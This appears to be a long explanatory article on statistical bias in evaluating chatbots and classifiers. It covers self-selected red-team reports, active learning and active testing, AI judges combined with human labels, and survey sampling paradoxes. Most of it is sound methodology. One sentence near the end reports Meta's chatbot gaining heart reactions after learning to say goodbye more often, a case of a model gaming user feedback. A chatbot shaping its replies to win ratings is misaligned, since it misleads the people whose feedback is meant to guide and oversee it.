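AI testers who report only failures create the same problem as volunteers who report only living bees. Twenty reports of dangerous medical advice could come from 25 attempts or 25,000, and without the number of attempts nobody can calculate a failure rate or tell whether a new model is better than the old one. At DEF CON, graders accepted 42% of visitors' submissions, but the accepted submissions made up only 15% of all recorded conversations, which is closer to how often an attempt succeeded. A log of every attempt gives red teams the total they need to calculate such rates, much as complete checklists do for eBird.

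Avicaching is much harder to copy for prompts, because there is no map of possible prompts. The organisers in New York could see which places had no records, count 116 places in two counties and aim for equal shares. Prompts have no natural borders or areas, so an organiser has to invent topics to divide them into, and can't see that a kind of request is missing if nobody has thought of it. Equal coverage also makes less sense for prompts, since some are far more common or more dangerous than others.

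The statistical corrections rely on geography as well. Diggle's method can estimate lead levels between two sampled places because nearby places tend to have similar levels. Weidinger and colleagues used software to map prompts by content, but two prompts that differ by one word may be close together on such a map and still get very different answers.

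## Algorithms that pick what people label

Avicaching's organisers could offer points for visiting a neglected field, but they couldn't send anyone there. When the items are digital, software can pick each one and show it to a rater. In active learning, the software picks the items whose labels should improve a model most. The organiser usually has people label a few random items from a large pool and trains a first model on them. The software then picks more items, often those the model is least certain about, and people label them. The cycle repeats until the budget runs out.

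An algorithm's picks can be as lopsided as a volunteer's, but the software can log the probability of each pick. It also picks each item before anyone has judged it, using only stored information, so judgements can be missing not at random only if raters skip some of the items they receive.

### A group that nobody checks

Known selection probabilities don't help if some of them are zero. Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example in which an algorithm has to learn a cut-off on a line. To apply this to a chatbot, suppose the line is reply length, and the algorithm must find the length above which it should call a reply faulty.

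| Replies, from shortest to longest | Share of pool | Truth | Mistakes with the algorithm's cut-off | Mistakes with the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 45% | All sound | 0 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 5% | All faulty | 5% | 0 |
| Group 3 | 5% | Shorter half sound, longer half faulty | 0 | 2.5% |
| Group 4 | 45% | All faulty | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100% | | 5% | 2.5% |

If people start by labelling ten random replies, there is a 35% chance that all ten come from the two large groups. The first cut-off may then fall inside group 3. The algorithm next picks the reply closest to the cut-off, which is in group 3, as is every later pick. It ends up with a cut-off in the middle of that group and twice the lowest possible error rate, however many labels people supply. Group 2 lies well below the cut-off, so the model classes all of it as sound and the algorithm never picks any of it for checking.

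Labeling 50 randomly chosen items first would cut the chance of missing both small groups to about 0.5%. But real items differ in many more ways than length, and Dasgupta and Hsu expect the problem to be worse with such items because there are more ways to miss a small group.

Their solution is to sort the pool into clusters of similar items and have people label random items from each. When the labels in a cluster nearly all agree, the algorithm moves most of the labeling to more mixed clusters and splits those into smaller ones where that helps. The algorithm can still waste labels. Suppose one cluster is 5% faulty and another of the same size is 50% faulty. The algorithm will draw ten times as many items from the second, even if no further split can separate its faulty items from its sound ones.

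### Weights from known probabilities

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, worked out how to reweight an algorithm's picks so that they give an unbiased estimate for the whole pool:

estimate = (1/M) Σ vₘLₘ

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1]

N is the number of items in the pool, and M is the number that people label. Items are numbered by m in the order they are picked, so m = 1 is the first pick. Lₘ is the item's value in the average, such as 1 for a faulty output and 0 for a sound one. The probability qₘ is the chance that the software would pick that item next, given its earlier picks. If the software is always equally likely to pick any remaining item, every weight vₘ is 1. An item with a higher chance of being picked than under this equal selection gets a weight below 1.

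The software never picks the same item twice, so the probabilities change after each pick. This makes the formula more complicated than dividing by a probability.

Take a pool of four outputs, one of which is faulty, so the true fault rate is 25%. People will label two of them. The faulty output looks suspicious, so the software gives it a 50% chance of being the first pick and each of the others a sixth. If it isn't picked first, its chance of being second is 60%. If it is picked first, its weight is

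v₁ = 1 + (2/3) × [1/(4 × 0.5) − 1] = 0.67

and the estimate is 0.67/2 = 33%. If it is picked second, its weight is 1/(3 × 0.6) = 0.56 and the estimate is 28%.

| When the software picks the faulty output | Chance | Raw fault rate | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Second | 30% | 50% | 28% |
| Never | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average** | | **40%** | **25%** |

On average, the raw rate is far too high and the weighted rate is exactly right. Picking two outputs at random would also give the right rate on average, but each estimate would be either 0% or 50%. The weighted estimates vary about half as much, with a standard deviation of 13 points versus 25. Good guesses about where the faults are can therefore make an estimate more precise, if somebody records the selection probabilities.

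Like any reweighting, this fails if some items have no chance of selection, and many active learning methods always take the highest-scoring item. The formula counts items that can never be selected as having no errors. In the pool of 1,000 chatbot outputs, where half of the 80 faulty ones are medical, an algorithm that never picked a medical output would give an estimate of 4% on average instead of 8%. To avoid this, Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking at random a small fraction of the time.

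Farquhar and colleagues also checked 15 of the most cited papers that built on an earlier study of active learning for images. Only two mentioned this bias, and neither corrected it.

### When the correction makes a model worse

Failing to correct for this selection bias may have done little harm. Farquhar and colleagues trained models on actively picked items, with and without weights that correct for the bias. The weights clearly helped when the model was a straight line fitted to curved data. For a neural network that learned to read handwritten digits, they removed the bias in the measured error but made accuracy on new images slightly worse.

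A second bias, overfitting, helps explain this. A neural network can fit the quirks of its training items, so it usually makes fewer errors on them than on new ones. Active learning picks unusually hard items, which raises the measured error. In the digit experiment, the two biases were similar in size and opposite in direction, so they partly cancelled. Correcting for the picks left the overfitting bias in place. A straight line can't overfit much, so almost all of its bias came from the picks and the correction was worthwhile.

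The researchers measured both biases, which makes this explanation fairly convincing, though the network had only about 80,000 parameters and little training data. By the same reasoning, a developer might train a reward model on unweighted picks but still need the weights to report how often the model is wrong.

### Testing a finished model with fewer labels

When people label items only to measure a finished model, no training takes place, so no new overfitting offsets the bias. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) applied the same weights to this problem in *Active Testing*. Without the weights, the tests clearly overstated how many errors a model made.

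The ideal method would pick each item in proportion to the model's error on it. In the pool of four outputs, the software would always pick the faulty one first, with a weight of 0.5, and every estimate would be exactly 25%. This is impossible in practice because it requires already knowing the errors that the test is meant to measure. Kossen and colleagues therefore used a second model, called a surrogate, to predict the first model's errors.

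Selecting items by the tested model's own uncertainty takes less computation, but it misses errors the model makes with high confidence. For a network that classified pictures of clothing, this approach was less precise than picking items at random. The best surrogate was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model that made different mistakes. Later experiments used groups of several networks as surrogates and gave every item a minimum chance of selection.

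Active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random testing to measure errors equally precisely on two of the simpler image collections, and about half as many on a harder one with 100 categories. This saves a lot of time when experts do the labeling. The savings depend on how well the surrogate predicts errors, and errors may be harder to predict in long chatbot replies than in small pictures.

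The weights also make the estimate correct only for the pool. If the pool consists of prompts that website visitors chose to write, even a perfect active test will measure only how the model does on those prompts.

Methods designed to pick items for training don't necessarily suit testing. Some items are so ambiguous that even experts disagree about them. Labelling more of these teaches a model little, so training methods are designed to avoid them, but a test has to include them because the model will also encounter them in use.

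### Searching for rare examples

Active learning works badly when the items of interest are so rare that the starting sample contains none. Josh Attenberg and Foster Provost ran into this problem at AdSafe Media, a company that helped advertisers keep their adverts off objectionable web pages. Between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million pages were objectionable, depending on the category. They proposed asking people to search for examples instead of labelling the ones the software picked, first in the working paper *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning* (2009) and then in *Why label when you can search?* (2010).

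The working paper compares the two approaches on six collections of text, where between about one item in 20 and one in 200 belonged to the wanted class. Search produced better classifiers from the same number of examples, usually by a wide margin. When the researchers made the wanted class as rare as one item in 10,000, neither random sampling nor active learning could reliably find even one member of it in 10,000 picks.

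Active learning also stalled on one collection of newsgroup posts. The model improved quickly at first, but then people labelled a long run of unhelpful items. The model had confidently classified whole groups of wanted posts as unwanted, much like group 2 in Dasgupta and Hsu's example. The software reached some of them only after going through the posts the model was less certain about.

Searching for an example usually takes longer than labelling one, so the comparison depends on cost. For the newsgroup posts, search and active learning were about equally good value when finding an example cost eight times as much as labelling one. At that ratio, the best approach was to start with search and switch to active learning once new finds stopped helping much. Attenberg and Provost report that, in practice, they could buy several hundred examples of a rare class for about twice the price of labels.

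However, the researchers only simulated search in these experiments, by drawing random examples of each class from collections that already had labels. Real searchers would probably find well-known kinds of hate speech first and might never think of others, just as Anthropic's red teamers never asked for harmful code. Random draws don't depend on what a searcher thinks of, so the experiments probably make search look more effective than it is. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge this possibility, but also note that real searchers might do better than the simulation if the first examples they found were especially informative.

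### Paying for confident mistakes

With Panagiotis Ipeirotis, they then built a system that used real searchers to find pages a classifier got wrong with high confidence, described in the 2011 paper *Beat the Machine*. Random checks rarely find these errors. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier is right 95% of the time, people have to check about 20,000 pages to find one page of hate speech that it missed. They will also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it wrongly flagged.

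The system invited Mechanical Turk workers to submit web addresses that would fool the classifier. They earned a cent for every five submissions and up to 50 cents for each one that succeeded. The team had to revise the rules several times:

- At first, workers waited up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded. The team added an immediate display of the classifier's verdict, with human judges confirming the result later.
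- Workers then mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged as hate speech, because these were easier to find. The team made missed hate speech a separate task.
- A flat bonus rewarded trivial and serious mistakes equally, so the team made it proportional to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer.

For comparison, other people checked a random sample of pages spread evenly across the classifier's confidence levels.

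| Classifier | Errors among pages in the random sample | Errors among workers' submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | Over 25% |

In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been completely confident that the page was harmless, while most errors in the random sample were close calls. The errors that workers found also seemed to form patterns, so a developer could learn from them.

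The percentages make searching look more efficient than it was. Workers saw the classifier's output before submitting a page, so they could discard pages it got right, and the table doesn't count the time they spent on those. Like red teamers' finds, the submissions also can't show how often the classifier fails. The random sample could be reweighted to estimate an overall error rate, because its pages were drawn with known probabilities.

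### Training on trick questions

In adversarial data collection, people interact with a model and write examples meant to make it fail, which developers may then use for training. *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this produces better training data. The researchers randomly assigned crowd workers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages either in the ordinary way or while trying to fool one of two language models, BERT or ELECTRA. Everyone earned 75 cents for five questions, and those trying to fool a model earned another 15 cents for each success.

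The team then trained models on equal numbers of questions about the same passages. The table shows how often a third model, RoBERTa, gave exactly the right answer after training on each set. The middle column uses questions chosen at random from all those that workers wrote while trying to fool BERT, including failed attempts.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on all attempts to fool BERT | Trained on ordinary questions |
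|---|---|---|---|
| Written to fool RoBERTa in an earlier project | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6% | 40.4% | 41.3% |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0% | 43.3% | 47.0% |

Training on trick questions improved results on other trick questions, including those in DROP, a dataset also written to defeat a model, but it usually worsened results on other test sets. BERT, for example, did significantly better on nine of 12 outside test sets when trained on ordinary questions rather than trick ones, by more than ten points on six of them.

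The bonus seems to have narrowed the range of questions people asked. In the test data, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT may have been good at dates, which would have given workers who noticed this a reason to avoid asking about them. Keeping only the successful attempts narrowed the range further, which may be why models trained on those attempts did worse on most tests than models trained on all of them.

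The disadvantage shrank when the researchers mixed the trick questions with 23,100 existing ones. These models are also tiny by 2026 standards, and a narrow set of examples might harm today's models less because they are trained on far more text. But the workers were assigned at random, so different kinds of people choosing different tasks can't explain the differences in what they wrote.

### Choosing which replies to compare

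Preference data are expensive, so researchers have tried to limit human comparisons to the most informative pairs of replies. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) describes a system that keeps a running estimate of each reply's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate, then uses both to select the next pair. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours pairs that are nearly tied.

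The reward model formula shows why near-ties are useful. If a fraction p of raters would prefer reply A, the information one comparison gives about the difference in scores is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when raters split evenly and 0.09 when they split 90 to 10, so the near-tie gives almost three times as much information. The calculation assumes that raters' choices reflect the quality of the replies. If raters who see no difference tend to pick the longer reply, or whichever came first, a reward model trained mostly on near-ties will learn those habits.

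*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection. The researchers used direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, and had the chatbot write new replies throughout training. Their algorithm first picked the prompts on which the chatbot's replies were least predictable, then the pairs of replies with the largest predicted difference in quality. AI judges made the comparisons. The resulting chatbots were preferred about as often as, or less often than, those trained on random pairs, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long.

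Active selection made training more stable for one small model, Gemma-2B. When the model was trained on random pairs to avoid harmful replies, its average score on tests of general ability fell by 10 to 12 points with two of the judges, because some runs failed badly. With active selection, the score barely changed.

This is only weak evidence against choosing near-ties, because Oh and colleagues tested one algorithm, and it chose pairs with large differences. Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and no people labelled anything during the experiment. Oh and colleagues suggest that a chatbot's own fresh replies are already varied enough for random pairs to work well. Random pairs also represent the prompts and replies in the pool, so a developer can use the same labels to estimate how often people prefer one model to another.

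### A few human labels and many AI judgements

AI judges can label every item in a pool cheaply, but their mistakes may lean in one direction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the resulting dilemma: relying on the judge alone gives a biased estimate, and relying on a small set of human labels gives an imprecise one. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos (now Arena's chief executive) and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines them:

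estimate = judge's average on all items + average of (human label − judge's label) on the items people checked

Suppose an AI judge flags 12% of 1,000 chatbot outputs as faulty. People check a random 100 of those outputs and find 9 faulty, while the judge had flagged 13 of the same 100. The estimated fault rate for all 1,000 is 12% + (9% − 13%) = 8%.

How much this saves depends on how often the judge agrees with people. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same reply as human voters in 68% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. At that rate, if people and the judge each choose either side half the time, the formula above needs about 27% more human labels than ignoring the judge would. A refined version gives the judge's labels less influence, but even with unlimited AI labels it saves only about 13%. With 90% agreement, it would save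 64%. The paper therefore tries to identify the comparisons where the judge is likely to agree with people and uses its labels only there.

Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same idea to training. They measure how much the training error differs between human labels and the AI judge's labels on the same comparisons, then use the difference to correct the error on the much larger AI-labelled set. If different chatbots wrote the replies in the two sets, they reweight the human-labelled comparisons to match the AI-labelled ones. In their experiments on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the results came close to those from training on only accurate labels, although some tests used AI models in place of people.

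The method assumes that the prompts in both sets come from the same source, which would not be true if the human labels came from volunteers who chose their own topics. A correction learned mostly from coding questions could be wrong for medical ones, and reweighting the replies would not fix it. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that human oversight is most needed in areas such as safety and mental health, where expert ratings remain the standard. Few people raise these topics when they choose for themselves.

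Software can also choose which of the judge's verdicts people check. Brawand, Peterson and colleagues' *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) has people label more items where the AI predictions are uncertain, then uses weights to correct for the uneven selection. Ranking models is harder because the software may pick the next pair to compare based on earlier votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most earlier methods assume this doesn't happen, and offers one that allows for it.

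An AI judge's confident mistakes remain a problem even when each output's chance of being checked is known. Suppose a judge rates 900 of 1,000 outputs as sound with high confidence, but 10 of them are faulty. Its ratings of the other 100 are uncertain. People check half of the uncertain outputs and 2% of the high-confidence ones, 68 in all. There is an 82% chance that they find none of the 10 faulty outputs, and the estimated fault rate is then one percentage point too low. If they find one, it counts as 50 because only 1 in 50 high-confidence outputs was checked, and the estimate is four points too high. Checking 10% of the high-confidence outputs would make each faulty one found count as 10 instead, but it would take 72 more labels.

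## Combining expertise with representative sampling

The example of a thousand chatbot outputs assumed that raters judge correctly whatever they pick. Real raters differ in skill. This is a good reason to let them choose, because a doctor who picks medical outputs will catch faults that other people miss. But an organiser can use the doctor's skill without letting the doctor choose which medical outputs to judge.

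### Who judges and what they judge

The target population is the same as before. It has 200 medical outputs, 40 of them faulty, and 800 everyday ones, also with 40 faulty, so the true rate is 8%. Suppose now that generalists, who have no medical training, miss half of the medical faults, while medical experts catch all of them. Everyone judges everyday outputs correctly, and nobody mistakes a sound output for a faulty one. The organiser can pay for 100 judgements, with these average results:

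| Raters | Who picks the outputs | Medical: judged / faults found | Everyday: judged / faults found | Raw fault rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalists | Random draw | 20 / 2 | 80 / 4 | 6% |
| Experts | The experts | 60 / 12 | 40 / 2 | 14% |
| Generalists | The generalists | 60 / 6 | 40 / 2 | 8% |
| Experts for medicine, generalists for the rest | Random draw within each topic | 20 / 4 | 80 / 4 | 8% |

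Randomly assigning outputs to generalists gives a representative sample, but generalists miss some faults, which lowers their estimate to 6%. Experts who choose their own outputs make no mistakes, but they choose too many medical ones, which raises their estimate to 14%. Generalists who also prefer medical outputs reach the correct 8% by coincidence, because they miss half of the faults in those outputs and the two errors cancel. If they missed only a quarter, their estimate would be less accurate, at 11%.

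The last design reaches 8% by a sound method, because the organiser matches raters to topics and randomly selects the outputs they judge within each topic. It also needs only 20 expert judgements, compared with 100 when experts choose freely.

An organiser who wants to find faults as well as estimate their rate can have experts judge 60 random medical outputs and generalists judge 40 random everyday ones. On average they will find 14 faults, as many as the experts who chose freely, and reweighting by topic still gives a rate of 8%. The typical error of the estimate rises only from 2.5 percentage points to 2.8. Experts who choose freely will find more faults only if they can spot suspicious medical outputs before judging them, but then reweighting by topic no longer gives the right rate.

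All of this requires somebody to sort the outputs by topic first. If they mistakenly send a random tenth of the medical outputs to generalists, the estimate falls only to 7.8%. It could fall further in practice, because the medical outputs that are hardest to recognise may also be unusually risky, such as grapefruit recipes for somebody who takes heart medication.

Experts can also recheck a random share of the generalists' work. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a formula for the best share when a cheap rater judges everything:

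p = √[ (c_g / c_h) × D / (V − D) ]

Here c_g and c_h are the costs of a cheap and an expensive judgement. For yes-or-no verdicts, D is the share of outputs on which the two raters disagree, and V is the variance of the expensive rater's verdicts. Experts would call 20% of the medical outputs faulty, so V is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and generalists would disagree with them on 10%. If an expert costs ten times as much as a generalist, the best share for experts to recheck is 41%. With only 2% disagreement, the best share would be 12%. With 10% disagreement, it would be better to have experts judge everything if an expert cost less than about 1.7 times as much as a generalist. The organiser has to estimate D from a trial, and experts have to recheck a random part of the work there too, because generalists who chose which verdicts to send to an expert would probably send the ones they felt unsure about.

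Experts have to recheck much more work to find out which raters are good than to estimate the overall fault rate, because rechecks of everyone's work count towards the overall estimate. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), judging individual raters is infeasible because an expert would have to inspect a few hundred of the 1,000 comparisons that each person on the team might make in a week.

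### What 100,000 self-selected ratings are worth

A popular chatbot might write 10 million replies and receive 100,000 ratings. So many ratings would seem to make up for some bias in who gives them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error:

sample average − true average = ρ × √[(1 − f) / f] × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the values in the population. Across all replies in the population, ρ is the correlation between whether somebody rated a reply and whether it is faulty. If people are more likely to rate faulty replies, ρ is positive and the sample average is too high. The formula follows from the definition of a correlation, so it holds however people chose which replies to rate, as long as their judgements are correct.

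Suppose 8% of the replies are faulty and ρ is 0.01. Then σ is √(0.08 × 0.92) = 0.27, f is 1%, and the error is 0.01 × 9.95 × 0.27, or 2.7 points. The ratings will suggest a fault rate of 10.7%. The size of the random sample that would typically be this far off is about

f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ² = 0.0101 × 10,000 = 101

So 100,000 ratings give an estimate about as accurate as 101 random ones would. An analyst who ignored selection would be very confident in a wrong estimate, reporting a margin of error of 0.2 points.

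Here, even a correlation of 0.01 means that users are 38% more likely to rate a faulty reply than a sound one, since they rate 1.34% of faulty replies and 0.97% of sound ones. That preference is mild compared with that of Yahoo's listeners, who were 16 times as likely to have rated a song they loved as one they hated. If the chatbot's users rated twice as many replies with the same preference, the correlation, ρ, would rise to 0.014 and the error would still be 2.7 points.

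Random selection typically keeps ρ within about 1/√N of zero, where N is the size of the population. For 10 million replies that is 0.0003, about a thirtieth of the correlation in the example.

Meng estimated ρ for a large online survey before the 2016 US presidential election by comparing its answers with the results. It was about −0.005 for Donald Trump's support, so Trump voters were slightly less likely to take part and say how they would vote. With that correlation, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

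He could do this only because the election revealed the true answer. Weights may reduce ρ, but Meng doubts that they can bring ρ close to its level under random selection in a large population, because the estimated selection probabilities contain errors and uneven weights magnify any remaining correlation.

Size helps when a sample includes most of the population. Meng compares records covering 80% of a population with a random survey that samples 1% and has a 60% response rate. The records give the better estimate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times as large as the survey's. For records covering half the population, the factor is 13. Few people click feedback buttons, so the resulting ratings cover a far smaller share of their population than either set of records.

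### Vaccine surveys with 250,000 answers a week

The COVID-19 vaccination campaign gave researchers a rare chance to check large surveys against official counts. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

| Survey | Answers | How it reached people | Error by mid-May 2021 |
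|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Invitations on Facebook | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | Text messages and emails | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 a week | A panel recruited by post, with tablets for people who had no internet | 4 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly answers gave a less accurate estimate of vaccine uptake than ten random answers would have. Facebook invited a random sample of its users, but people still decided whether to answer. Even after weighting, the share of respondents without a college degree was nearly 20 percentage points too low, and people without a degree were less likely to have had the vaccine. An organiser who invites users to rate randomly chosen replies could have the same problem if most users ignore the invitation.

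The Census Bureau did weight its answers by education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high. The people who answered must therefore have differed from others of the same education and race, much as a rater may favour faulty outputs within a topic. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar contrast in India. The Facebook survey there typically had 25,000 answers and an average error of 37%, while the error of a designed survey with 2,700 answers averaged 14%.

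Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the Facebook survey, replied to an earlier draft of the American study in *Big data, big problems*. They accept that the survey overestimated vaccination, but point out that Meng's formula only covers estimating an average. They had designed the survey to detect changes quickly, such as a sudden rise in symptoms in one county, and a constant bias doesn't hide a rise. They also calculated how large a random sample would have to be to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did. It would have needed nearly 4,000 people on March 27, 2021, one of the survey's worst days, and 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

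This is a strong reply for rankings, but the bias changed over time. Bradley and colleagues found that the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the rise in vaccinations as well as their level. According to *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, most surveys in Germany underestimated vaccination early in the campaign, and most later ones overestimated it.

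Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot could likewise show which topics cause the most trouble, or that something broke overnight, even if the percentages are wrong. But they would mislead if an update changed when people click. For example, Meta's chatbot received more heart reactions after it learned to say goodbye more often.

### How peer reviewers' expertise was measured

Computer science conferences provide some evidence on how much matching raters to items by expertise improves their judgements, because they have to match thousands of papers with reviewers. Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to review, which is a form of self-selection. Software also estimates their expertise on each paper by comparing it with their own publications. The organisers combine the bids and estimates into a score for each pairing, and the software finds the assignment with the highest total.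 Ordinarily, this gives them no way to learn how well other pairings would have worked.

Some conferences have added randomness for a different reason. Groups of reviewers had conspired to get each other's papers and praise them, so the organisers capped the chance that any reviewer would receive any particular paper. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) uses the resulting randomness as an experiment. It covers a workshop with 95 papers, 35 reviewers and a 50% cap, and AAAI 2022, a large conference with 8,450 papers, 3,145 reviewers and a 52% cap.

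To estimate how a different assignment rule would have performed, they reweighted the reviews:

weight of a review = chance of the pairing under the other rule ÷ chance under the rule in use

If a reviewer had a 50% chance of receiving a paper and would certainly have received it under the other rule, the review counts twice. If the other rule would have given the reviewer a 25% chance, the review counts half. The outcome was the reviewers' self-reported expertise on each paper.

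The workshop had given equal weight to reviewers' bids and to how well submissions matched their publications. Giving the publication match 75% to 90% of the weight would have significantly raised the expertise of the assigned reviewers. This suggests that publications are a better guide to expertise than bids are. At AAAI, however, giving more weight to enthusiastic bids might have raised expertise slightly, so bids probably contain some useful information.

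Randomness reduced expertise very little. At the workshop, removing it would have left expertise about the same, except for a small improvement at one intermediate setting. At AAAI, a cap of 60% or more would have raised expertise slightly. But the software was choosing among fairly good matches, so these results provide little evidence about assigning papers entirely at random.

Saveski and colleagues could assess only pairings that had some chance of happening under the original rule. When they gave the workshop's publications more than 90% of the weight, many of the resulting pairings had been impossible under that rule, and the estimates became very uncertain. To narrow the range, they assumed that a reviewer who matches a paper better on every measure has at least as much expertise on it. This held for 76% to 80% of the pairs of reviews where they could check it. The outcome measure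 is also imperfect, because reviewers who feel expert don't necessarily write better reviews.

A developer could add the same kind of randomness to medical ratings by giving each output a 90% chance of going to an expert and a 10% chance of going to a generalist. Out of 1,000 medical outputs, the experts would judge about 900 and call 20% of them faulty, while the generalists would judge about 100 and call 10% faulty. Because the outputs would be assigned at random, the gap would measure how much expertise affects the ratings. The experts' verdicts alone would still give the right fault rate for medicine.

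### Six designs and three purposes

Organisers can mix choice and assignment in many ways. The table compares six designs by how well they suit each use of the judgements.

| Design | Estimating a rate | Finding failures | Training a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random core plus free stream | Good, from the core | Good, from the stream | Good if the core mixes raters and topics |
| Menu of neglected items | Poor | Good for known gaps | Adds variety |
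| Quotas by topic | Good only if choices within a topic ignore quality | Good for listed topics | Adds variety |
| Higher pay for gaps | Poor | Good if the pay attracts skilled people | Adds variety |
| Random assignment within expertise | Very good | Fair, better with extra weight on risky topics | Good only if some raters judge other topics too |
| Logs of what raters were offered, skipped and tried | Shows how wrong the estimate could be | Turns finds into success rates | Helps to correct uneven selection |

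### A random core and a free stream

In this design, raters spend part of their time on randomly selected outputs and the rest on outputs they choose. Suppose the chatbot with 10 million replies has a random core of 1,000 judgements as well as its 100,000 self-selected ratings. The core alone has a typical error of 0.9 percentage points. Averaging all 101,000 judgements would give about 10.7%, about the same as without the core. The best weighting would give the core 91% of the weight and reduce the typical error only to 0.8 points, so the organiser may as well use the core alone to estimate the overall rate.

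Replies that raters choose for themselves are more useful than a random sample for finding rare faults. If a fault occurs in one reply out of 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 replies has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. Survey researchers have the same problem with small groups. *Blending of Probability and Non-Probability Samples* (2019) concerns people who care for military veterans. Veterans who served after September 2001 made up 0.8% of the US population in 2014, so a random survey of 1,000 people would include about eight of them. The paper therefore combines a small random sample with volunteers, who are easier to find.

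A random core can also help correct the ratings of outputs that raters chose themselves. *Methods for Combining Probability and Nonprobability Samples Under Unknown Overlaps* (2022) uses a random sample to estimate how likely each person was to end up in a self-selected sample, and the resulting weights can be used for any question in the survey. For chatbot ratings, the core can show how much more likely users are to rate faulty replies than sound ones, just as Yahoo's random songs showed which songs its listeners tend to rate.

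The core stops being random if raters can quietly skip outputs they dislike. Organisers are also likely to cut it first when money is short, because a random sample of ordinary replies turns up few interesting faults.

### Menus, quotas and extra pay

Menus preserve some choice, which may keep volunteers interested. When Bennett's team limited forecasters to the ten least popular questions, forecasts spread more evenly and accuracy didn't noticeably suffer. But people can still choose by quality within a menu. Suppose an organiser offers random outputs, 8% of them faulty, and raters are twice as likely to pick a given faulty output as a given sound one:

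| Outputs on the menu | Fault rate among the picks |
|---|---|
| 1 (assignment) | 8% |
| 2 | 10.5% |
| 10 | 13.7% |
| All of them | 14.8% |

Even a menu of two options introduces a clear bias, though a much smaller one than free choice does. A menu of neglected topics also can't include topics nobody has thought of.

Quotas set how many outputs raters must judge on each topic but let raters choose which ones. If raters must judge 20 medical outputs and 80 everyday ones, but still pick faulty medical outputs at twice the rate of sound ones, they will report a fault rate of 10.7%, the same as reweighting by topic gave. Unlike reweighting, though, quotas prevent a topic from having so few judgements that each one needs a very large weight.

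Extra pay can draw raters to neglected topics without forcing anyone, as eBird's points drew birdwatchers to neglected farmland. But it attracts people who want the money, whether or not they know the subject. If a bonus for medical outputs mainly draws generalists, the organiser will collect plenty of medical judgements while half of the faults go unnoticed. Paying for each fault would reward easy finds, so it seems safer to pay qualified people a higher hourly rate for neglected topics. Weidinger and colleagues also paid their red teamers by the hour.

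### Random assignment within expertise

Some AI projects already match raters to topics. STAR had medical professionals and fact-checkers judge conversations in their fields. In *Cheems* (2025), a project to build reward models for Chinese, software sorted prompts by category and assigned them to 29 professional raters based on expertise and past performance.

*A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) reports that matching workers with suitable tasks can improve the quality of their answers, but that commercial platforms have adopted few of the published methods. Complicated methods take time to set up, which is hard to justify for a single job. Splitting outputs into a few topics and sampling at random within each topic is simpler.

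There may be too few experts to judge more than a small part of a topic. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (2025) uses an AI model to label every item and sends experts the ones it is least certain about. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026), a paper on labelling cell types, has experts review a randomised selection of the incoming items and aims to keep the error rate among the unreviewed labels below a chosen level. Random reviews can also catch some of the mistakes the model makes confidently.

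Strictly matching raters to prompts can harm a reward model, because tying each kind of rater to one kind of prompt recreates the confounding that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar described. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) recommends data that reflect the preferences of the people who will use the chatbot, but also notes that many existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human judgements improve them further. In medicine, these two points conflict. One solution is to show the same replies to experts and patients, asking the experts whether the advice is correct and the patients whether they understand it.

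### Recording what raters skip

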